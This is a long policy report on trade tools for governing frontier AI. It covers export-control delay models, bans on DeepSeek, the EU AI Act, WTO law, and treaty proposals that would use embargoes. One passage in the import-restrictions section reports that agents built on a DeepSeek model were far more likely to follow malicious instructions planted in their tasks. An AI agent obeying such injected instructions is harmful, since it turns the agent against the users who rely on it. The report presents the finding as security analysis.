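| Month | Cost without the control | Willing actors | Cost with the control | Willing actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 16 | $400 million | 4 |
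| 8 | $50 million | 32 | $200 million | 8 |
| 16 | $25 million | 64 | $100 million | 16 |
| 24 | $12.5 million | 128 | $50 million | 32 |
| 32 | $6.3 million | 256 | $25 million | 64 |

If the authorities can keep watch on 32 actors, they cope until month 8 without the control and until month 24 with it, a gain of 16 months. In general, a control that multiplies the cost by *m* adds 8 × log₂ *m* months, so a tenfold increase adds about 27 months and a hundredfold increase only doubles that, to about 53.

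Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows, because a larger budget then gains more time. In the example, doubling the budget gains eight months if costs grow in proportion to the number of actors, and 16 months if they grow with its square root. Checking a few large cloud companies that serve thousands of customers, for instance, would cost less than checking each customer.

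The example assumes that every actor has to pay to reproduce the ability. If somebody publishes the weights, the cost drops to little more than that of running the model, and the remaining delay ends immediately. The argument also covers only one fixed ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw. A government that only wants to stay ahead cares less if others can cheaply build last year's model, as long as its own companies keep improving theirs. But a model that is dangerous when only one country has it is still dangerous a year later, when many groups have it.

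### The precedents: encryption and CoCom

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to make it harder for adversaries to communicate in secret. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, while American companies pressed for the right to sell abroad. By 2000 the government had removed most of the restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski think that open-weight models raise the same problem.

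The comparison with encryption fits public models better than private ones. A good programmer could write a working encryption program from a published paper, but rebuilding a frontier model from a paper takes an enormous amount of compute. Private weights can therefore stay scarce for a time, especially if chips are scarce too. Once a developer publishes the weights, the model is as easy to pass on as an encryption program.

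During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom covered machines and blueprints, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Coordination among suppliers deals with the free-riding that hampered the controls on chipmaking machines.

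A CoCom for frontier models would be harder to set up than the original. The countries that made the relevant machines in the Cold War were mostly on the same side, whereas today's leading models come from the United States and China, and each wants above all to keep its technology from the other. The United States and its allies could agree to withhold private models from China, but they could not stop Chinese companies from publishing their own. Keeping dangerous weights away from criminals everywhere would require both countries to take part.

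### The case for controls that only delay

Delaying attackers' access to a model helps if defenders get it first and repair the flaws it finds, leaving fewer to exploit. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that AI may already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, so a delay helps only those with the staff to make repairs.

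Sytsma would use the time to control the other things people need to turn an AI ability into harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon, for example, needs materials and laboratory equipment as well as instructions. Governments could still restrict the materials and equipment after the model had become cheap and common.

An American control on access to AI models can't delay the spread of their capabilities for long unless other countries also hold back, because Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average and their developers have usually published the weights. The delay may be longer for cyberattack capabilities, where Kimi K3 was well behind the best private models, and it would grow if China's licences slowed open-weight releases.

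The harm from the delay also depends on who loses access. The order of 12 June cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5, including that of organisations using it to defend computer systems. The exemption of 26 June restored access only to those defenders on an American list. For defenders in allied countries who were not on the list, the order delayed repairs as well as attacks.

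## Import restrictions: Chinese models abroad and the EU's market rules

Governments can also restrict the AI that enters their own countries. Most that have done so have targeted Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, by restricting an app or what officials may use. The European Union instead sets conditions that every developer, wherever it is based, must meet before offering a general-purpose model there.

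### Blocks, device bans and procurement orders

DeepSeek's chatbot app became popular around the world in January 2025, and several governments acted against it within weeks.

| Government | Date in 2025 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | Early February | Banned it in public agencies |
| Australia | 4 February | Banned it on federal government devices |
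| South Korea | 15 February | Suspended new downloads until 28 April |
| Germany | 27 June | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content |

Italy, South Korea and the Berlin commissioner tried to restrict the public's use of DeepSeek, not just officials' use. All three relied on data protection law, because DeepSeek sends its users' data to China. DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea allowed downloads again after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

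In the United States, a Pentagon agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states also barred it from government devices (NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*). A Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, requires all civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with other companies' products built on its models (IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026)). Contractors must check whether they or their subcontractors have used such products in government work, and report any they find within three business days (Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026)). The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued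 parallel orders, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian order as the broadest.

Congress was considering wider procurement bans in October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill covering the whole federal government and a section of the Senate's defence bill that names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent. Neither was law yet.

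Private American companies are allowed to use Chinese models. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose this use on their websites. According to the report, officials wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. The government also has stronger powers over foreign information technology, which could cover AI services. In 2024 the Commerce Department used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

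### Usage before and after the restrictions

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) reported in *State of AI* that it served more than five million developers and offered over 300 models. OpenRouter usually measures traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each about three quarters of an English word.

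| Period | Chinese share on OpenRouter | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% | Tokens, open models only |
| Average for 2025 | About 13% | Tokens, open models only |
| 7–13 September 2026 | 48% | Tokens |
| 5–11 October 2026 | 48% | Requests |
| 16–22 November 2026 | 53% | Tokens, models in the top nine |
| 23–29 November 2026 | 66% | Tokens, models in the top nine |

The first two rows are from ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025), which also put the highest weekly share of 2025 at nearly 30 per cent. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reported the October share. The other rows are calculated from token counts in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*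 (2026).

By late November, Chinese models accounted for a majority of OpenRouter's traffic. Their true share was probably a little higher, since the November figures leave out Chinese models below ninth place. But the majority depended on one model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, which processed 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens in the last week of the month. Chinese models processed 43 per cent of the remaining traffic.

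The stronger claim, that Chinese *open-weight* models carry the majority, is harder to confirm because the counts include every Chinese model, whether or not the developer published its weights. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) normally publish their weights, and counting only their four listed models gives a share of about 52 per cent, a bare majority in a single week.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It excludes use through developers' own services, the big cloud companies and consumer apps. Its users can switch models easily, which favours cheap ones. DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens in October, against $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-A Ilbo.

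TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that on a similar platform run by Vercel, open-weight models from all countries processed 56 per cent of tokens in August 2026 but accounted for only 14 per cent of spending. Anthropic alone accounted for 64 per cent of spending. Chinese developers have won a great deal of routine work but much less of the work customers pay most for.

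Usage of Chinese models kept growing while governments were restricting them. This is weak evidence that the restrictions failed, because they applied to officials and app users, while OpenRouter's data cover developers. The growth does suggest that bans on official use have not deterred many private developers.

### Why a ban on an app misses the weights

Questions typed into DeepSeek's app go to the company's servers in China. But DeepSeek has also published the weights of its models, so any company with enough chips can download them and offer the same models from its own data centre. Users' questions then go to that company, without involving DeepSeek. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that more than 40 providers offer DeepSeek's most popular model on OpenRouter.

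Microsoft treated DeepSeek's app and its model differently. It added the R1 model to its cloud service in January 2025, but its president told the Senate that May that employees were not allowed to use the app. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, but told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. A US federal website also used an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

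For some purposes the gap doesn't matter. A government worried that China might read its officials' prompts can accept a Chinese model that runs on servers in Virginia. Most of the reasons DHS gave for its order concern DeepSeek's servers, its collection of personal data and Chinese laws on access to that data. DHS also said the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order covers American products built on DeepSeek's weights, though most of its stated reasons don't apply to them.

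Other risks, such as political biases or weak defences from training, are part of a model's weights and remain wherever it runs. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Running such a model in an American data centre protects the customer's data but does not fix this weakness.

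To restrict the weights, a government has to regulate its own companies, as the DHS order does through contractors. The Senate's defence bill also covers "derivative models", which developers make from a listed model by further training, distillation, compression or merging it with another model. A new model counts if it is "substantially derived" from the listed one. According to Zhou, the rule is meant to stop developers evading the ban by relabelling or slightly changing a listed model. But an inspector who sees only a model's answers could rarely prove where the model came from. The American maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and a customer using Composer 2 would have no obvious sign of that.

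American companies that use Chinese models also face a free-riding problem. Each company saves money by choosing the cheaper model, while any harm from national dependence on Chinese AI falls on the whole country. Publicly disclosing the choice would give companies with a reputation to protect a reason to pay more, but would have little effect on companies whose customers don't care.

### China's filing rule for AI services

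China regulated AI services before foreign models became a concern in its domestic market. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required any provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The provider must also keep answers in line with "core socialist values". If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

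The rule applies to the service, regardless of the model's origin. A Chinese company that offered an American open-weight model to the public would need approval, just as it would for a Chinese model. Companies that use AI only internally or for research are exempt, which leaves some room for foreign models.

China's regulator had registered 346 AI services by the end of March 2025. Foreign developers have mostly stayed out, partly by choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Apple, which uses ChatGPT in other countries, turned to Alibaba for its Chinese iPhones. Together, China's approval rules and the foreign companies' own restrictions amount to something close to an import ban on public AI services. This protected Chinese developers from their strongest competitors while they were catching up, although nobody knows how much it helped them.

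### The EU AI Act as a condition for entering the market

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the company is based in Europe, the US or China. Offering a model for download or through paid access counts as placing it on the market. The provider must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

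The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Providers of models with free and open licences are exempt from some documentation duties and don't need a representative, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The largest Chinese models known in October 2026 were above the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of the one in China's draft export list.

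The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also require the provider to comply or to reduce a serious systemic risk and, as a last resort, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

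That last power makes the Act a conditional import rule, because the Commission can end a foreign model's access to the EU market if its provider doesn't meet the conditions. This gives a company with large European sales a strong reason to comply. A developer that gives its weights away and has no office in Europe has little to lose there, and a recall cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

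The AI Act covers the use of a model's weights better than an app ban does. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a European company that builds a product on a model takes on the provider's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution. The Commission can therefore hold a company within its reach responsible.

The EU also tries to regulate how developers train their models. Its copyright duty applies even if the copying took place in a country that allowed it. The Montreal Protocol's members gave up a similar attempt because customs officers could not tell from a circuit board how the factory had cleaned it. The EU can ask for documents instead of inspecting the product, but it still depends on the provider to describe its training honestly.

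The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or research on models before their release. It also would not apply if a developer built a very dangerous model in another country, used it there and never offered it in Europe.

### Is there a Brussels effect for AI?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe meets the European standard, finds it cheaper to make one product than two, and so follows the standard everywhere. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite as an example Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them.

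Whether this happens with AI depends partly on what a rule regulates. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so a rule about training data or tests before release could affect the one version sold everywhere. Rules about use are less likely to spread, because a provider can easily switch off a feature in one region by checking where the user is.

There is some evidence for the effect. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to describe how they will assess and limit severe risks, and a company that does this for Europe has little reason to be less careful with the same model elsewhere. But several signatories had already published such policies, so the code may not have changed their practice much. Meta refused to sign, xAI signed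 only the safety chapter, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The main evidence against the idea that EU rules make companies change their products is that some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model, and its licence denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. Apple launched its AI features in the EU about half a year late. Lancieri and colleagues note that such companies cited legal uncertainty. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and Meta's dispute was largely about using Europeans' data for training, so the AI Act was not the main reason. Both decisions came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so they show how companies react to European regulation in general.

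Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the near future, because governments treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They expect countries to regulate separately in sensitive areas such as computing power and to cooperate where it benefits them. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments must choose between letting companies shop for the weakest rules and splitting up the market, and that clubs of like-minded countries may form to avoid both. Schwab and colleagues found no mandatory model evaluations outside the EU, which supports the doubts about a Brussels effect.

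The size of the European market also limits what the EU can require. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year in Europe after running costs. It will comply with the rules if that costs $100 million, but if it costs $700 million, the developer will leave, and European customers will lose the product while the developer goes on building the same model for everyone else.

### Can an import ban stop a model from being built?

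Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and would earn $3 billion over its lifetime after running costs, with 40 per cent of that income from the home market, 20 per cent from the EU, 15 per cent from other rich countries and 25 per cent from the rest of the world. Import bans would stop a profit-seeking developer from building it only if they removed more than two thirds of that income.

| Who bans the model | Income left | Profit after development |
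|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| The EU | $2.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| The EU and other rich countries | $1.95 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Every foreign country | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

Even a ban by every other country would not stop this project, because income from the home market alone covers its cost. If the home market provided only 20 per cent of the income, the same ban would leave the developer with $600 million in income and a loss of $400 million. Bans are therefore more dangerous to developers in small countries than to those in the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models.

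A ban can prevent a model's development only if it is in force, or credibly threatened, before the developer spends the $1 billion. After that, the developer will keep offering the model as long as it earns more than its running costs. A government whose own companies already rely on the developer's models will find it hard to make that threat credible.

The example treats development as all or nothing, but a developer can also build a smaller model. Suppose income rises with the cube root of spending, so that eight times the spending only doubles the income, and that $1 billion of spending still brings in $3 billion. Without bans, $1 billion is the most profitable amount to spend. If bans remove 20 per cent of the income, that amount falls to about $720 million, and if they remove 60 per cent, to about $250 million. Import bans could therefore slow commercial development well before they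 stopped it. This would hold only for companies mainly after profit. A company that expects the first superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance would spend more than current sales justify.

A state can also replace the income a developer loses to import bans. If a government paid half the development cost, bans would have to remove more than five sixths of the income to stop the project. If it paid the full cost, no ban would be enough. Bans also have little effect on a developer that gives away its model's weights and earns hardly anything from foreign users. They would have the most effect on companies that sell expensive closed models abroad, which are mostly American. Existing restrictions mostly apply to cheap Chinese models, whose developers have much less foreign income to lose.

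An import ban may increase the number of places where companies build AI, because a protected market gives local developers customers they might not win in open competition. This helps a country that wants its own AI industry, but it would make an agreement to slow AI down harder to reach, because more developers would have to agree.

### What trade law allows

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) treat goods and services differently, and AI is traded as both. Chips, robots and medical devices are goods. Access to a model over the internet is most naturally a service, while a downloaded file of weights is harder to classify. If an American company downloads free Chinese weights and runs them itself, it is not clear that China has exported anything.

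The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids bans and quotas on imported goods and requires governments to treat foreign products no worse than similar domestic ones. It allows exceptions, for example to protect health or conserve natural resources, provided a government doesn't use them to discriminate unfairly. These exceptions can cover the way a product was made. The United States once banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, rejected the way the ban worked. In 2001 it accepted a revised version, after the United States had tried seriously to negotiate and let exporters use other methods that protected turtles equally well. A ban on goods made with unsafe AI might pass on similar grounds, if the importing government could show the connection to health or safety and treated all countries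 alike.

The rules for services, set out in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), are looser. Governments generally have to treat all foreign countries alike, but they must open their markets and treat foreign suppliers the same as domestic ones only in sectors they have listed. Most of these lists date from the 1990s and don't mention AI, but they can still apply to it. In a case Antigua brought over online gambling, the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that an American commitment on recreational services covered gambling, though American negotiators hadn't intended it to, and that a total ban on remote supply broke that commitment. Many countries have listed computer services, so a similar argument over AI is likely. GATS also has exceptions, including for public order, public morals and privacy. Italy's order against DeepSeek would be easier to defend on privacy grounds than a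 general ban on Chinese models.

Both agreements also have a security exception, which lets a government take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The exception covers supplies for the armed forces and measures taken in war or another "emergency in international relations". It also covers action under the United Nations Charter to keep the peace, so a Security Council resolution on dangerous AI would give a trade ban a firm legal basis.

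Governments disagree about who decides whether an emergency exists. The United States has long held that each government decides for itself. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that judges may check whether there is an emergency, such as armed conflict or a serious crisis, and that the government's measures must be plausibly related to it. In 2022, another panel rejected the American claim that steel and aluminium tariffs met this test. General worry about what AI might do would probably not count as an emergency under these rulings, but a serious cyberattack by a foreign state might.

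The procurement bans are the easiest to defend legally. The main duties of equal treatment in both agreements do not cover what governments buy for their own use, and China has not joined the separate WTO agreement that opens government contracts to foreign bidders. The EU's AI Act is also fairly easy to defend because it sets the same rules for European and foreign providers. But nearly all the most capable models come from outside Europe, so foreign companies bear most of the burden. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) warns that domestic rules can distort trade in this way even without intent to discriminate.

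In practice, these rules restrain governments less than their wording suggests. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since the end of 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did after the steel ruling. Its trading partners can still retaliate with tariffs. Aaronson is also concerned that discriminatory AI policies will reduce trust between countries. That loss of trust would do the most damage if the United States and China are in an assurance game.

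## Treaty proposals that would use trade penalties

Researchers have drafted several AI agreements that would penalise outsiders through trade, as the Montreal Protocol did. Three differ mainly over which countries have to join first. One would start with a group of countries that certify each other's regulation of AI. Another needs the United States and China to lead a halt. A third would start without either of them, with middle powers, which are countries that have some influence but far less than those two.

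### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check that a country had written agreed safety standards into law and could enforce them, while the country's own regulator oversaw its developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips and models.

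Aviation already works much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short. For AI, the standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the firms that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A small group of countries could start and admit others later. Members would pay for regulators and inspections, though a poorer country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. The arrangement would presumably continue indefinitely, as aviation's has.

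Members of a trade ban are usually tempted to leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making compliance with the ban a condition of certification. Suppose ten countries are certified, one of them larger than the rest. Each of the nine smaller countries has AI trade worth 30 with the largest and 5 with each of the others. If a small uncertified country offers one of the nine trade worth 5, accepting would mean losing its certificate and trade worth 70. It therefore refuses, without anyone having to organise a punishment.

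The same rule could make the group collapse. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key market might lead others to leave too. Suppose the largest country leaves. Each of the nine that remain has trade worth 40 if it stays with the others and 30 if it follows the largest country, so they all stay. If one follows anyway, staying and leaving are each worth 35 to the others. Once a second follows, staying is worth 30 and leaving is worth 40, so the rest leave.

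Certifying countries also makes customs officers' work easier, because they only need to know where the AI came from. Even that can be hard to tell when a machine contains parts from several countries. Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody auditing, which tracks certified timber through every company that handles it, and say there are methods for marking digital files. Neither would reveal that an engineer had used a foreign chatbot to design a part. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence systems, because Trager and colleagues expected arms control to be slower and harder. It would therefore not restrain a government that built frontier AI itself.

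### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping development until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Under their November 2025 draft, an Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

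The draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would prohibit another run of that size, though people could keep using existing models.

The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The American rule on overseas data centres starts at about 750 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the cluster runs at half its peak speed, 16 chips need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory onward.

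Better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, so the draft also restricts research. Members could not fund, host or teach banned work anywhere, including in non-member countries.

According to MIRI, countries outside the treaty would lose access to members' chips and chipmaking machines, and members would ban imports of AI services from those countries. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds sanctions and asset restrictions, and allows narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. An earlier draft, *Article XII*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, calls for trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before any attack, except in emergencies.

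Members would give up the benefits of more capable AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Scher and colleagues also admit that the United States would lose its lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Monitoring countries outside the treaty also costs money, which is hardest on small economies, so MIRI expects the United States, China and other large founders to pay most of the cost at first.

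Critics objected that a country outside the agreement could keep developing AI. MIRI replies that outsiders would have too few chips, and that the chips they had would wear out. This is plausible as long as both superpowers are members, since they and their allies control almost the whole supply chain. But the draft assumes that these two countries, the most able to build superintelligence, will agree to join, so its penalties would apply only to other countries.

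### Starting without the superpowers

The third design is meant to supply the missing pressure. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* describes middle powers as too weak to compete for superintelligence and largely unable, on their own, to make the superpowers stop. They may resort to what it calls a "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The same researchers then drafted an agreement that would let middle powers act together.

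The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous AI research, the penalties would rise in steps announced beforehand, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

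The penalties are meant to push countries into a system of inspections such as MIRI's. They would presumably end for each country that joined, while the limits on AI would last as long as the system did. Until a country joined, members would lose export sales and American or Chinese AI services their companies use, and would have to share the cost of any retaliation.

The population threshold is harder to meet in practice than the output threshold. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Taiwan together have well over 20 per cent of world output but only about 9 per cent of the population. To meet the population threshold, they would need India or several other large developing countries, whose governments mostly want more AI. The EU and India could just meet both thresholds by themselves. That coalition would have a large market, but lithography is the only critical link in the chip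 supply chain that it would control.

### What middle powers could withhold

A trade penalty can work only if the country outside the treaty would rather comply than lose the trade, members are willing to keep the penalty in place, and customs officers can recognise the restricted goods. Customs officers can easily recognise chips and chipmaking machines. AI services are harder to restrict, because blocking them does not stop people from using models whose weights have been published.

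The chip supply chain is where middle powers hold goods that others cannot quickly replace.

| Good | Main producers | What the United States would lose | What China would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) | New machines for its chip factories | Nothing new, as it could never buy them |
| Advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all of Nvidia's supply | Mainly chips it rents abroad or smuggles |
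| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Most of its supply, apart from Micron's | Whatever still gets past American controls |

An embargo would thus hurt the United States far more than China, because American export controls already cut China off from most of these goods. Southeast Asian countries could hurt China by no longer renting computing power to it, but the United States is already pressing them to stop. American officials could easily see an even-handed embargo as helping their main rival.

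Trade penalties would not immediately stop either superpower's AI development, because its existing chips would keep working. The proposal for a middle-power agreement estimates that superpowers could build their own supply chains in a handful of years. A superpower's government would therefore have to decide whether the gains from advanced AI are worth several years of isolation.

A trade embargo deters a superpower much less when its leaders think superintelligence is close. Suppose isolation costs the country 10 units a year, and its leaders see a 30 per cent chance of winning the race to superintelligence after *T* years, with a prize worth *V*. Leaving aside the danger of the technology, they keep going if 0.3*V* is greater than 10*T*. The prize must therefore be worth more than 333 units if they expect superintelligence in ten years, but only about 67 if they expect it in two.

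Critics of the middle-power agreement similarly argued that leaders who expect superintelligence in two to five years would accept enormous losses for a decisive advantage. One reply in defense of the proposal was that economic measures could still slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to strengthen their military deterrence. This implies that trade penalties alone may not be enough. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but the researchers themselves call nuclear deterrence against AI development "exceedingly shaky", since the red lines would be vague and the threat all-or-nothing.

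The coalition's best hope is that one superpower joins it. Either could badly damage the other by doing so, which might turn the race into cooperation. China would put the most pressure on the United States, because it would add its minerals and market to the embargo on chips. If the United States joined instead, China would lose its markets but otherwise face little beyond existing American controls.

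### Retaliation and whether the threat is believable

The countries that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain would lose the most from an embargo. American companies, for example, account for most of TSMC's sales. Suppose twenty members each value a slower race at 4, and an embargo on the United States costs Taiwan 20, South Korea 15 and the Netherlands 5. The group gains 80 and loses 40, but all three suppliers would lose by taking part. The other seventeen members could cover the suppliers' net loss of 28 and still gain 40. If Washington then offered Taiwan a security guarantee worth 30 to leave, the group would have to pay far more to keep it.

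Critics object most strongly that the United States could put pressure on members one at a time, even though the agreement has them act in unison and share the cost of retaliation. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. Taiwan could also hardly sign as a state, since few governments recognise it as one. The Dutch position is weaker than the table suggests, because ASML makes the light source for its machines in California and the United States claims control over foreign equipment with American parts. Defenders of the agreement call the objection a good point. They suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, and say that governments would ultimately need to be deeply convinced that superintelligence threatens them.

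China can retaliate too. *Beijing hold'em*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, says China's mineral monopoly gives it coercive power over European industry, and calls the EU's response so far reactive and ineffective. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, finds the EU particularly vulnerable to such pressure. The EU has had a legal instrument for countermeasures since 2023 but still lacks clear guidelines for using it. A coalition whose largest market hesitates to defend its own trade would struggle to convince the superpowers that it would accept a much bigger loss over AI.

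Others think Europe has more power than it uses. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that Europe controls several chokepoints that could deter the United States and China, and that it could lead coalitions of middle powers. Schmucker's *The Alliance of Middle Powers* (2026) also favours such coalitions, as an answer to coercive trade measures from the two countries. But both papers are concerned with protecting Europe against coercion, whereas an embargo started by middle powers would expose them to retaliation they could otherwise avoid.

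Governments may also lack the conviction that the proposal depends on. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers do not grasp how far and how fast AI is advancing. A government that expects ordinary technical progress has no reason to risk its trade over superintelligence.

Governments have discussed these designs publicly only in general terms. *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit in Évian, reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called on middle powers to work together towards a rules-based order they could sustain. He was speaking about the international order as a whole, and the EU's recent trade agreements with Mercosur, India and Australia show that it is more interested in opening markets than in closing them. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes all three designs unlikely to be adopted, and China would probably see the middle-power coalition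 as one of the exclusive groups it objects to. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

### Rewards instead of penalties

Rewards can bring in countries that penalties would only antagonise. MIRI's plan would give members supervised access to shared computing clusters for socially useful work, and lower-income members would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO or a separate body to spread safe AI technology. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has an article on sharing benefits, but it only obliges members to collaborate on establishing measures later, whereas the Montreal Protocol's fund had money in it.

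Some plans would go further and let members build the most advanced systems together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several. Miotti and Wasil would let only one multinational consortium train models using more than 10²⁴ operations. Tolga Bilge's treaty draft would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory and cap the laboratory at 2.5 × 10²⁵. Members would own part of whatever the project built, which would address the fear that a freeze makes other countries' lead permanent.

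Members could also join to learn the techniques and then leave. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn technological secrets. Access to computing over a network is a safer reward than chips or model weights, since the other members can cut it off when one cheats. But governments that want independence will value it less for the same reason, as the French president's reaction to the American order of June 2026 showed.

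The middle-power coalition has the least to offer. Its members make machines, processors and memory, but American companies design most AI chips, and the best models are American or Chinese. The United States can therefore offer countries more. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up its goal of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and a place in the Stargate data centre programme. The research group Forethought advises other middle powers to make a similar bargain by helping the United States against China while it still needs them.

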